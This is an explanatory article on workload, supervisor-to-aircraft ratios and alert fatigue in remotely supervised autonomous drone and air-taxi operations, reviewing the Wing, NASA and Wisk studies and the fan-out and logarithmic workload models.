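# Operator workload and alert fatigue in remotely supervised autonomous flight

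## What a remote supervisor does

In remotely supervised autonomous flight, aircraft fly themselves while a person on the ground monitors them and intervenes when something goes wrong. Delivery drones already work this way. Bobby Healy, founder of the drone company Manna, estimates in KIRO 7's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* that his firm, Wing, Amazon and Zipline will together make about 10 million deliveries in 2026, nearly all of them in the United States. Developers of cargo aircraft and air taxis plan to use the same approach.

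The person on the ground has several titles. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "pilot in command", many drone companies use "remote pilot in command", and Wisk, which is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, uses "multi-vehicle supervisor". A remote supervisor (or operator) rarely steers the aircraft. They watch the flight, judge whether the automation is handling the situation, and give a command when it is not.

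This kind of safeguard works only if a person has attention to spare at the right moment. Workload, the demand that tasks make on a person's limited attention and time, can use up that attention. Even a person with attention to spare may develop alert fatigue, responding to alerts more slowly, more superficially or not at all after many that needed no action.

### A shift at a delivery centre

At Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, supervisors work in an office. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Mark Blanks, Wing's head of flight operations, compares the room to an air traffic control centre, where one person may be looking after flights in Virginia or in Texas. After a customer places an order, someone at the launch site loads the package, and the drone climbs vertically to a cruising height of about 150 feet. According to Wing's *Our commitment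 to a safer way to deliver*, it then flies at up to roughly 60 miles per hour, hovers at about 25 feet over the address, lowers the package on a tether and returns to its charging pad. Wing's software plans the route, checks the aircraft's health and handles many faults by itself. The supervisor has no joystick, and nobody on the ground receives live video from the drone.

The supervisor therefore learns about the fleet largely from the screens. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) set up a workstation close to the one Wing's supervisors use. The left monitor showed Wing's delivery interface, with every drone in flight and a weather report in the corner. Most of the right monitor showed crewed aircraft in the area that broadcast their positions by radio (a system known as ADS-B), and a chat channel ran down the side. Supervisors clicked on an aeroplane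 to see its details, scrolled through the list of drones, and zoomed or panned the map.

Crewed traffic matters most when a helicopter or light aeroplane flies low enough to meet the drones. Software handles much of the separate problem of other companies' drones. Over Dallas, competing operators exchange coordinates automatically. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), a company press release, reports that nearly 10,000 flights a month by the operator Flytrex overlapped with other operators' flights. That is more than 300 a day, and supervisors could hardly settle each one by message.

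Trevor Wischnewsky supervises Flytrex drones within a three-mile radius, with up to ten at once during the busiest times, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. Weather is the most common hazard in the job. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and he brought the drone back.

Supervisors spend the rest of the shift monitoring the fleet's health and handling messages from colleagues, and some of this work is mundane. DroneDJ reports that Wing's supervisors check whether each returning drone has settled correctly on its charging pad, and send ground staff to move it if it has not.

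A supervisor who intervenes has only a few commands to choose from. Wing's supervisors can pause the system, which stops further drones from setting out. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) lists four commands that UPS Flight Forward, the parcel carrier's drone arm, described to the agency: Hold, Reverse Course, Resume and Emergency Land. The chief executive of Dexa, which delivers groceries and food, said in TechTarget's *AI drones undertake high-risk jobs along the supply chain* that a pilot can order a drone to land, go to a safe zone or launch its parachute. Some systems let the supervisor command the whole fleet at once. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, about drones for police and inspection work, advertises single-click commands that pause every aircraft, bring them all to a lower altitude or send them all home.

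These commands mostly select manoeuvres that engineers have already prepared, so the supervisor needs little manual skill to send one. The hard part is spotting the one aircraft that needs a command among many that are behaving normally, and choosing the command in time to help.

### Why one person watches several aircraft

People in the field write staffing as a ratio of supervisors to aircraft. In a 1:1 operation, one supervisor watches one aircraft, and in a 1:N operation, one supervisor watches N aircraft. In an m:N operation, a team of m supervisors shares N aircraft, and members can pass responsibility for an aircraft to each other in a handoff. UPS Flight Forward planned to begin at 1:1 from its remote centre in Kentucky, with a more senior pilot available to help several supervisors. At his busiest, Wischnewsky supervises ten drones, which is a 1:10 operation.

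When an aircraft develops a fault, a lone supervisor (1:N) must deal with it while watching the others, whereas a team (m:N) can divide the work. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, who are drawing up procedures for multi-aircraft flights, propose handing off the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. This protects the rest of the fleet from neglect if a colleague is free and the handoff is quick. The handoff is probably justified when a fault needs sustained attention, but may not be when it needs only ten seconds of work.

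Money is the main reason for raising N. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues expect that the industry will need supervisors who manage several vehicles at once to cut costs and meet demand. Skydio calls staffing the "number one hurdle" for organisations expanding their drone programmes. The pressure is greatest in delivery, where each flight is short and earns little. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber and Zipline aim for a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029.

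If each delivery keeps a drone in the air for 20 minutes and flights are spread evenly over a 12-hour day, meeting that target would put about 28,000 drones in the air at any moment. The companies would need 28,000 supervisors on duty at a ratio of 1:1, or 2,800 at 1:10. These assumptions are crude, and mealtime peaks would raise both figures, but the tenfold difference would remain.

Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* explains that its newer drones launch from docks on the sides of buildings, perhaps at thousands of sites, and that posting a pilot at each would be fragmented and expensive. A central room avoids this, and once the supervisors sit together, it is natural for each to watch more than one site. Regulators limit that number, and companies run trials to show that a higher number is safe.

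### How air-taxi supervision differs

UPS Flight Forward planned its routes at about 275 feet, under visual flight rules and in airspace where controllers do not direct traffic. Its supervisors can therefore go through many flights without speaking to a controller. An air taxi flying under instrument flight rules, by contrast, needs a clearance from air traffic control, follows the route and altitude that the controller assigns, and relies on the controller to keep it apart from other aircraft flying under the same rules. With no pilot on board, the supervisor must listen for each instruction, repeat it back and make sure that the aircraft complies.

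Radio work of this kind is hard to combine with watching several aircraft. Controllers call when they choose and expect an answer within seconds. A supervisor with three air taxis must work out which one the call is for, answer, enter the change and watch for the result, while a second controller may be calling another of the three on a different frequency. Julie Adams, the lead researcher on the Oregon State work with Wing, told the m:N Working Group that in the operations she had compared, changes in workload came from communication demands and not from the number of aircraft. If that holds for air taxis, the ratio of aircraft to supervisors that suits delivery drones is a poor guide to the ratio that would suit passenger flights.

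Carrying passengers also limits the options in an emergency. A small drone can come down under a parachute, but an air taxi needs somewhere to land with people on board, and several parties on the ground need to know about it. The job of air-taxi controller hardly exists yet, but Deloitte's speculative job description for 2035 includes coordinating emergencies with air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and the managers of vertiports, the landing sites that air taxis would use. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* gives little detail, but it names two measures, ranking alerts by priority and automating routine tasks, and says the company is fitting its findings to existing air traffic control.

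In both kinds of operation the supervisor has to maintain situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Distance makes this harder. As Politowicz and colleagues point out, a pilot on board can check the instruments by looking out of the window and feeling the aircraft move. A remote supervisor has only sensor data and any camera pictures, which can arrive late or drop out. A supervisor may also see every symbol on the screen without understanding what is happening or being able to predict what will happen next. Adams and colleagues tested comprehension by asking Wing's supervisors which crewed aircraft was behaving most erratically, and prediction by asking whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes.

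### Alerts and contingency modes

An alert is any signal by which the system calls for the supervisor's attention. Designers grade alerts by urgency, commonly from an advisory, through a caution, to a warning that demands action at once. UPS Flight Forward's traffic display, which works from a ground radar, shows how the grades follow one another:

| Display | Condition | What the supervisor does |
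|---|---|---|
| Blue icon | The radar has detected an aircraft | Stays aware of it |
| White icon | The aircraft has entered the tracked area and is heading for the zone where alerts begin | Follows its path |
| Yellow icon, "caution, caution" | It is inside that zone, but on course to stay "well clear" of the drone | May manoeuvre |
| Red icon, "warning, warning" | It is inside that zone and not on course to stay well clear | Must manoeuvre |

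"Well clear" here means a separation of at least 250 feet vertically or 2,000 feet horizontally. The radar, alerts and manoeuvres together keep an uncrewed aircraft away from other traffic, a function aviation engineers call detect and avoid.

A false alert signals a condition that does not exist, as when a radar identifies a flock of birds as an aeroplane. A nuisance alert is technically correct but needs no action. The yellow stage in UPS Flight Forward's design will probably produce some nuisance alerts, because it sounds for aircraft that are on course to pass at a safe distance. It prepares the supervisor for a possible red alert, but it also interrupts them when no red alert follows. The company told the FAA that its radar tests had shown "minimal false tracks", although the Air Line Pilots Association objected that the public could not see the results. Even a radar with no false tracks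 would cause nuisance alerts, because it would report every harmless aeroplane that crossed the yellow zone.

In many systems, the supervisor acknowledges an alert by pressing a button to confirm having seen it. This takes a moment and often silences the sound, but it does not prove that the supervisor understood the alert.

When something fails, an aircraft adopts a contingency mode, a pre-planned behaviour such as holding, returning, diverting or landing at once. The typical trigger is lost link, the loss of the radio or network connection through which the supervisor commands the aircraft. If a failure of the main flight computer cuts the link to UPS Flight Forward's drone for longer than a set time, the drone goes to the nearest of several landing areas along the route. If it leaves safe flight limits, it releases a parachute without waiting for a command. Healy told KIRO 7 that Manna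 keeps everything related to safety on board because "networks can never be reliable".

### The chain from event to response

When the automation leaves an event to the supervisor, safety depends on a series of links. A light aeroplane that strays towards one of UPS Flight Forward's drones would set off the following sequence:

1. An event occurs: the aeroplane turns towards the drone's route.
2. The system detects it: the radar picks up the aeroplane, and software projects its path.
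3. An alert appears: the icon turns yellow, then red, and the spoken warning sounds.
4. The supervisor notices the alert.
5. The supervisor understands it: which drone is at risk, and where the aeroplane is heading.
6. The supervisor decides whether to hold, turn back or land.
7. The supervisor sends the command.
8. The aircraft responds: the command crosses the network, and the drone manoeuvres.

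If any link fails, the drone stays on its original course unless something on board intervenes. There is little time to act, because an aeroplane at 100 knots covers 2,000 feet in about twelve seconds, and the drone's own speed can shorten that further.

Remotely supervised systems differ in how much collision avoidance they leave to the supervisor. NASA researchers have flown drones with software that steers around other traffic on its own, while the supervisor only observes the new route. In UPS Flight Forward's design, the supervisor carries out the avoiding manoeuvre. Overloading the supervisor therefore weakens the main protection against a collision in the UPS design, but only a backup in NASA's.

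Too many alerts can keep a supervisor from noticing and understanding a problem. Someone who has heard forty cautions that required no action may silence the next without looking at the map. The system's log would then show a prompt acknowledgement, just as it would if the supervisor had understood the danger. Supervisors can also be slow to notice changes that trigger no alert and appear only as altered text on the screen. Adams and colleagues ran simulated shifts in which a rise in the wind from 12 to 22 knots appeared as a change from "16012KT" to "17022KT" in a line of weather code. Supervisors often took some time to notice that the weather report had changed.

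A supervisor can respond too slowly even when every link is working. Response time runs from the start of the alert to the supervisor's command, or in some studies to the aircraft's manoeuvre. Noticing, understanding, deciding and commanding each take a few seconds or more, and the drone needs time to move. If the total exceeds the time before the hazard arrives, even a correct command comes too late. In a 1:N operation, the supervisor may also have to finish with another aircraft before responding to the alert, a delay that tests with a single drone don't measure.

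An aircraft's response to a problem creates new work for the supervisor, which does harm when it comes at a bad time. After a drone diverts and lands, someone must confirm that it is down, work through a checklist and send a colleague to collect it. This is manageable for one drone at a quiet time, but a squall or a network failure can put many drones into contingency modes at once. If UPS Flight Forward's control software fails, the company's procedure has the supervisor transfer the drone to a backup station, then try to reconnect or land it from there. With ten drones in the air, a supervisor following that procedure would have to make ten transfers just after losing the screen that showed where the drones were.

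## How workload changes as aircraft are added

A company that wants one person to supervise ten or a hundred drones has to work out how much attention each extra aircraft takes. Researchers model this in two ways. In older models, every aircraft adds the same amount of work, so ten aircraft take ten times the effort of one. In newer models, the supervisor watches a single scene, and each extra aircraft adds less work than the one before. The two kinds of model give very different workload estimates at the fleet sizes delivery companies are considering.

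### Fan-out

The older approach comes from research on ground robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. They derive it from how long a robot keeps working usefully and how long the person spends on each interaction with it. A common version of the formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a person can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then needs to put it right:

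FO = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a supervisor can leave each aircraft alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute to check it and give it an instruction. Fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10. The supervisor spends a minute on each aircraft in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe the same situation using attention demand and free time. One aircraft demands a tenth of the supervisor's time and leaves the other nine tenths free.

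An engineer can raise fan-out by improving the autonomy or the interface. Either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds gives a fan-out of 19. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues therefore treat autonomy and interface design together when they ask how many robots a person can manage.

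Ten aircraft is an upper limit that holds only under generous assumptions. Two aircraft must never need attention at once, or one of them has to wait. Dealing with one aircraft must not create work on another. The supervisor must also lose no time in switching between them. If it takes 20 seconds to recall what an aircraft was doing, each interaction lasts 80 seconds instead of 60, and fan-out drops from 10 to 7.75. Finally, the supervisor must have no other duties. If weather, traffic and messages take up 40% of the shift, the limit falls from ten aircraft to six.

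A supervisor working at the full fan-out has no spare time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo used an experiment and a simulation to study teams of operators sharing independent robots, and found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

The formula has a more basic problem for delivery drones, because it is hard to say what counts as an interaction. A Wing drone normally completes its delivery without any instruction from the supervisor. If a flight lasts 20 minutes and the supervisor gives it one five-second glance, the formula gives a fan-out of 241, which is not a sensible basis for staffing a control room. A supervisor may still need to monitor a drone that can fly unattended. Most of what needs attention, such as a low-flying helicopter or a rising wind, comes from outside the drones and affects many of them at once.

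### A logarithmic model for delivery drones

Adams and colleagues ran into this problem when they prepared their study with Wing. They wanted to predict the supervisors' workload with IMPRINT Pro, a modelling tool that breaks a job into small tasks and estimates the mental and physical demands of each. The standard tool adds the same amount of workload for every new aircraft, however capable the aircraft is. The researchers replaced that rule with a logarithmic one:

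w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring the fleet, a is the workload of monitoring one aircraft, n is the number of aircraft, and r sets how quickly the workload grows. The natural logarithm of 1 is zero, so a single aircraft gives a workload of exactly a. With r = 0.5, the value the researchers chose, the two rules compare as follows:

| Aircraft | Logarithmic rule | Same amount per aircraft |
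|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00a | 1a |
| 10 | 2.15a | 10a |
| 30 | 2.70a | 30a |
| 90 | 3.25a | 90a |

Going from 30 to 90 aircraft raises the predicted monitoring workload by about 20% under the logarithmic rule and triples it under the other.

Adams and colleagues justify the logarithm by reasoning that people scan a larger group of objects on a screen more efficiently, so search time grows more slowly than the group. They also assume that workload rises in proportion to search time. This reasoning is plausible when all the drones behave alike and an odd one stands out, but less so when the supervisor has to read a label next to each drone, because searching sixty drones then takes about twice as long as searching thirty.

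The researchers did not estimate r from Wing's operations. They used a value of 0.5 from Adams's earlier work on a drone-swarm programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, and on a study for the FAA. However large r is, the formula cannot give an increase of more than 32% between 30 and 90 aircraft, because the logarithm of 90 is 32% larger than the logarithm of 30. Anyone who doubts that workload grows this slowly therefore has to dispute the use of a logarithm, since changing r cannot raise the increase above that limit.

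The formula also covers only routine monitoring. The researchers modelled bad weather, the survey questions and encounters with crewed aircraft as separate tasks, and added their demands to those of routine monitoring.

### What the Wing pilots did

Six of Wing's pilots took part in the study. The researchers discarded a seventh pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. Each pilot supervised simulated deliveries over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas, in two 60-minute trials on the same day. In the first trial, three pilots had drones flying from 10 launch sites, with an average of 27 in the air, and the other three had 24 launch sites and an average of 31 drones. In the second trial, all six had 24 launch sites and an average of 76 drones. About 90 drones were in the air in second trials held during the first week of testing and about 62 in those held during the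 second week, and the researchers could not find out why the numbers differed.

Each trial had six ten-minute blocks in the same order: a routine period, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, a routine period, an encounter with two crewed aircraft, a routine period and bad weather. The pilots wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate and breathing, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and armbands that measured muscle activity. An algorithm turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, where scores below 20 counted as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. The pilots also rated their own workload twice in each block and answered three questions that tested their situation awareness.

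| Measure | 27 drones | 31 drones | 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload predicted by the task model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from the sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own ratings, converted to a percentage | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The task model put all three conditions in overload, but the sensor scores never reached it. They were mostly in the normal range and fell into underload while the first drones were taking off and again briefly late in the trial with 76 drones. The pilots' own ratings were lower still. They averaged 18, and the lowest possible score was 14, so the pilots felt hardly any load.

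During routine periods, having more drones in the air made no reliable difference to the sensor scores. An encounter with a single crewed aircraft raised them slightly, by about the same amount whether the pilot had 30 drones or 76. In the later minutes of the double encounter, workload rose a little more with the larger fleet, though the researchers stress that the difference was small. The difference is also hard to attribute to the number of drones, because the two crewed aircraft were much further apart in that trial and the pilots could not look at both together.

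The task model's predictions were furthest from the sensor readings in the double encounters. It predicted scores of 102 and 119, above the top of the sensors' scale, while the sensors gave 26 to 28, among the lowest scores of the day. The model treated the two crewed aircraft as independent tasks and added their demands. Adams and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the modelling tool, which is reasonable if the wearable sensors can detect a real rise in workload.

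Where the pilots looked helps explain why the scores stayed flat. With about 30 drones in the air, about 45% of their eye fixations fell on the display of crewed traffic. With 76 drones, that share rose to 54%, while the share on Wing's own delivery interface fell to 19%, from between 21% and 25%. The pilots also used the mouse less, averaging 206 interactions in the trial with 76 drones, down from 263 in the trial before. Only about 40 of those 206 were with Wing's interface, or roughly one for every two drones in the air.

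The pilots spent most of their effort supervising the airspace, which held the same sort of crewed traffic whether 30 or 90 drones were flying in it. The interaction time per aircraft, on which fan-out depends, had fallen almost to zero.

### Whether the results overturn the older theory

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the claim by Adams and colleagues that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that a pilot's performance suffers as the number of aircraft rises.

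The main difficulty is that every pilot flew the trial with 76 drones second, after an hour of practice with fewer. Practice clearly made the work easier. Between the first and third routine periods of the first trial, the average sensor score fell from 31.7 to 25.3 for the pilots with 10 launch sites and from 34.2 to 24.5 for those with 24. Several pilots said they felt busier at the start because they did not know what was coming. The task model predicted that the larger fleet would raise workload by 18%, or about five points on a score of 29. A practice effect of six to ten points could easily hide a rise of that size.

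In the third routine periods, by which time the pilots had settled down, scores differed slightly more between fleet sizes than the overall averages did. The score was 27.7 with 76 drones, against 25.3 and 24.5 with the smaller fleets. With six pilots and scores that varied this much, the difference may well be noise. The comparison does show that the overall averages were nearly identical partly because the pilots were unsettled at the beginning of the day. The researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of fleet size if half the pilots had flown the larger fleet first.

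The traffic encounters were also undemanding. The researchers designed them so that the correct response was to watch the crewed aircraft without pausing deliveries. Eye tracking confirmed that the pilots looked towards the parts of the map where the crewed aircraft were, but it could not show whether they would have stopped the fleet in time if one had come closer.

The pilots did worst with the bad weather, the only event that required a command. In the first trial, four of the six wrongly answered an awareness question asked just over two minutes after the weather report changed, because they had not yet noticed the change or acted on it. Three of them were still wrong at the next question, more than five and a half minutes after the change. In the second trial, one pilot was still wrong at that point. The researchers attributed the improvement to learning, since by then the pilots knew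 that bad weather came at the end. The researchers had also told most of the pilots roughly when to expect a new weather report.

These lapses barely show in the overall awareness scores because most of the questions were easy. When no encounter was under way, a pilot asked to name the most erratic crewed aircraft could name any aircraft on the display and be marked correct. Outside the weather block, "no" was the right answer to both questions about whether the system's status was about to change. A score of 93% was therefore possible even if most of the pilots were late for the one event in the hour that needed action.

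As the fleet grew, the pilots gave a smaller share of their attention to their own drones. That makes sense if drones never malfunction, and none did in any of the trials, so nobody tested whether the pilots would have noticed a malfunction.

Wing's involvement is also a reason for caution. The company has a commercial interest in high ratios. It supplied the pilots, simulator, interface and building, and its staff triggered the simulated encounters. There is no sign that this distorted the results, and the published report includes the late responses to weather, but a replication by an independent group would be valuable. It would also need more pilots. The researchers calculated in advance that six were enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

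The study is still strong evidence against the simplest version of the older theory, in which each drone adds a fixed amount of work. If that were true and monitoring made up most of the load, the sensor score would have risen from about 29 to about 76, an increase too large for practice to plausibly hide. For reliable drones on a routine day, workload does not grow in proportion to the fleet. A modelling study by Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess similarly found that the number of delivery drones had a small effect on workload and that other visual and cognitive demands accounted for more of the change. Two of its authors also worked on the Wing study, so it adds little independent support.

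### How good the earlier evidence was

The older theory also rests on weak evidence. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), which Adams co-wrote for the FAA-funded university project A26, reviewed about 100 papers on one person supervising several uncrewed aircraft. It found no field studies in which people supervised real aircraft on the kind of mission that companies now plan. Most of the experiments were simulations, many without realistic flight dynamics, and they used two to twenty vehicles. The participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate or aviation experience.

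The experiments also concentrated on surveillance, reconnaissance and search. In such work a person may have to study the video from each vehicle, so every extra vehicle adds another feed to examine. Workload may well rise faster there than at a delivery centre where supervisors receive no video. The reviewers also criticised the research for relying heavily on participants' own ratings of their workload, with very few studies counting safety outcomes such as lost aircraft or airspace violations.

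The A26 team then modelled two operations of its own. In the first, a supervisor in an office watches up to 100 delivery drones, each with its own task. The team calls this work "loosely coupled" because no drone has to coordinate with any other. In the second, which is "tightly coupled", up to 11 aircraft of different types work together to start controlled fires along a ridge in difficult terrain, as part of fighting a wildfire. The fan-out formula fits this second operation poorly because an instruction to one aircraft can change what the others need to do.

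The A26 team listed 38 unexpected events and ten kinds of distraction for the delivery case alone. The encounters and weather changes in the Wing trials are a small sample by comparison. The project also planned a simulation with human participants, but a 2021 revision removed it and expanded the modelling. A26 is therefore more useful as a guide to what researchers should test than as evidence of how many aircraft a person can handle, and it says that questions remain before the FAA can write substantial rules.

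### When the number changes during a shift

Most experiments keep the fleet size constant. In practice it rises at lunchtime and falls when the wind picks up, and the change itself might affect the supervisor. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

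Sixteen participants saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number rose by two, fell by two, or stayed the same from one clip to the next. Compared with clips showing the same number of drones after no change, they tended to rate their workload the same or higher after a decrease, and the same or lower after an increase. Hunt and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as a residue of the earlier effort and the lower ratings as a benefit of easing people in gradually. The other 18 participants saw up to 24 drones, with larger jumps. The pattern held for changes of four but not for changes of eight or more. Accuracy also began to change with these larger jumps, getting worse after an increase and better after a decrease.

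If the residue is real, a supervisor whose fleet has just shrunk may be less fresh than you would expect from the number of aircraft on the screen. A more mundane explanation is that people who rate one clip after another may stay close to the last rating they gave. That would make ratings too high after a small decrease and too low after a small increase, which is what the researchers saw, and the effect would fade when the change was large enough to make people reconsider.

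The researchers' account of large jumps is also awkward. They predicted that bigger jumps would push workload ratings further from the baseline, but the ratings moved closer to it. They still count the prediction as supported, arguing that a big change "shocks" people and resets their workload. Several participants did describe sudden increases as stressful. But counting colours for seven seconds is very different from supervising aircraft for an hour, and the researchers point out that software could do most of this monitoring. The experiment is a good reason to vary fleet size in trials with trained supervisors, but it provides no basis for limiting the number of aircraft.

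### The reported limit of four

A figure of four aircraft per operator, far lower than Wing's, has circulated since January 2026, when researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology presented their work at a conference in Orlando. The magazine Aerospace America quoted Virginia Stouffer, a consultant in the audience, as saying the researchers had indicated firmly that "more than four aircraft would be problematic". She called it the first practical indication of what the ratio should be. By July, in an article on a different trial, the magazine's reporter Paul Brinkmann was summarising the NASA work as a finding that more than four aircraft at a time could overwhelm one person.

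The researchers' work to that point did not establish such a threshold. They flew five drones at once at Langley's test range, but each supervisor watched only one. They then ran simulations in which operators monitored several aircraft and gave feedback, including on how the screens should look. The concern about larger numbers came from operators who looked at still images of a mock ground control station display with ten vehicles. They said that there was too much information and that monitoring ten vehicles would leave much less attention for the rest of the station.

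Because nothing in a still picture moves or fails, it cannot overload operators or be used to measure how quickly they respond or how much they miss. The operators were predicting how they would cope, and a designer can use such predictions to learn that a layout is too crowded. From these predictions, the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably need a new interface. They compared only two numbers of vehicles on one kind of display, which leaves open what happens at five or eight, or at ten with a better display.

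Other feedback from the same work also fits poorly with a limit of four. The operators consistently said they would not be able to monitor several vehicles at once and would have to rely on automation for the routine parts of a mission. This makes more sense as a description of how they expected to work, with the automation flying the fleet while the person deals with one problem at a time, than as a literal limit of one vehicle.

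In a magazine interview, NASA researcher Michael Politowicz said that the number of aircraft one operator can supervise depends on what the operator has to do. He gave no general limit, and said the question had proved much harder than his team had realised because findings from one type of operation did not carry over to another.

### Three air taxis in controlled airspace

Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor managed three autonomous aircraft. Wisk's supervisors worked from its laboratory in Mountain View, California, which was linked to an air traffic control simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated air taxis flew under instrument flight rules between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart, and the supervisors spoke to air traffic controllers provided by NASA.

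Unlike the Wing study, the trial required supervisors to deal with controllers who were using their existing tools and procedures, with other traffic in the same airspace. Annie Cheng, operations programme manager at Wisk, told Brinkmann that the four days of simulation included emergencies in which an aircraft might break off its approach and land elsewhere, and that one supervisor might face more than one at a time. If supervisors coped well with overlapping emergencies, that would be stronger evidence for a 1:3 ratio than uneventful flights would be.

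Wisk says the trial "substantiates the feasibility" of that ratio, but the public cannot check the claim. Wisk says it measured how long supervisors took to respond to radio calls, how far tasks fell behind, supervisors' situation awareness, and their workload on two standard rating scales, NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford Workload Scale. It published no results for any of these measures. It also did not say how many supervisors took part or what level of workload or delay would have counted as failure, and it declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights the simulation had included.

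Wisk has a commercial interest in the result. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026), the company regards a ratio of 1:3 as essential to making air taxis affordable. In an overview of its research on remote supervision, quoted in AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, NASA says only that one pilot "could potentially" manage multiple aircraft in future. The trial establishes that Wisk and NASA can run a realistic test of three aircraft per supervisor, but Wisk has not released the data needed to tell whether the supervisors had attention to spare or were barely keeping up.

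### Why the numbers disagree

The figures of seventy-six drones, four aircraft and three air taxis come from very different jobs, so they don't contradict each other. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a fourth simulation, also led by Adams, that makes the contrast clearer. Certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire. As in the Wing study, the pilots wore sensors and an eye tracker.

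Here, though, the pilots had to respond to radio instructions for individual aircraft from a coordinator called the air boss. For each instruction, the pilot had to find the right aircraft, send the command, hold down a button and repeat the instruction back, while listening to the pilots of crewed aircraft in the area. The pilot also had to change a flight path if a crewed aircraft came too close. The pilots managed four aircraft successfully even in complex situations, but they performed worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft entered the area at once from distant places. The university does not give figures for the decline.

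| Work | Aircraft per person | What the person did | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, Wing drones | 76 on average | Watched traffic and weather, and could pause the whole fleet | Sensor scores, ratings and awareness answers from six pilots |
| Oregon State University, wildfire | 4 | Answered radio instructions, commanded each aircraft, avoided traffic | Sensors and ratings, described without figures |
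| Wisk and NASA, air taxis | 3 | Spoke to controllers, handled emergencies | The company's statement |
| NASA Langley, as reported by Aerospace America | 10, on still pictures | Commented on a display | Operators' opinions |

Two crewed aircraft far apart had little effect on the Wing pilots, who had 76 drones, but caused trouble for the wildfire pilots, who had four. This is probably because the Wing pilots watched to see whether the fleet needed a pause, whereas the wildfire pilots had to move a particular aircraft while somebody was talking on the radio. In the university's description, the pilot at one point cannot make out the air boss's command because of a possible collision elsewhere.

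This contrast fits Adams's explanation that communication drives workload. She also listed the person's role, the complexity of the environment and the size of the area as factors, according to the m:N Working Group's summary of her talk, which Aptima compiled. DroneLife (2026) reports a similar view from Samantha Emerson, who leads Aptima's work on the subject for NASA. She says the right ratio depends on how much other traffic there is, how large an area the operator watches and the person's role.

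The explanation is convincing, but nobody has isolated communication in an experiment. Adams compared three types of operation that also differed in many other ways. The Wing study cannot settle the question because the researchers removed most of the communication from the job. The pilots did not speak to staff at the launch sites, and their only communication task was to monitor the chat window, which received fewer than one in 500 of their eye fixations. A direct test would keep the drones, traffic and weather the same and add radio calls or messages in half of the trials.

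Fan-out works badly for the Wing drones, but it is useful when the supervisor must handle radio calls for each aircraft separately. In an invented example, each air taxi gets one call every five minutes in cruise, and the supervisor needs 40 seconds to listen, reply, enter the change and check the result. Fan-out is then 300 / 40, or seven aircraft with a little time left over. Near the airport, the controller might call each aircraft every 90 seconds, which reduces fan-out to 90 / 40, or two aircraft. Whatever the exact timings, each additional aircraft brings a full share of calls, whereas in the logarithmic model each one adds less work than the one before.

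A supervisor with three air taxis could therefore be comfortable for most of a flight and overloaded during the approach. A company that assigns a fixed number of aircraft to each supervisor has to set that number for the busiest phase, or stagger arrivals so that only one or two of a supervisor's aircraft are near an airport at once.

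## How too many alerts change what the operator does

The Wing pilots could supervise 76 drones because they barely looked at most of them. Working that way is safe only if the system alerts the supervisor when a drone needs help and the supervisor responds. False and nuisance alerts make supervisors respond less reliably.

### Why most alerts are false when the danger is rare

A detector cannot tell for certain whether an aircraft is in danger, so it estimates the risk, for example from how close another aircraft will probably come, and sounds an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold. A low threshold catches nearly every danger but also triggers alerts in many harmless situations. Raising it reduces these false alarms but causes the detector to miss more dangers. Better sensors reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold only trades one for the other.

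Designers have generally chosen a low threshold for alerts, according to Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. The resulting false alerts add up, and when the danger is rare they can vastly outnumber the real ones. A low threshold seems sensible if you consider one alert at a time, since a miss may end in a collision and a false alert takes a few seconds.

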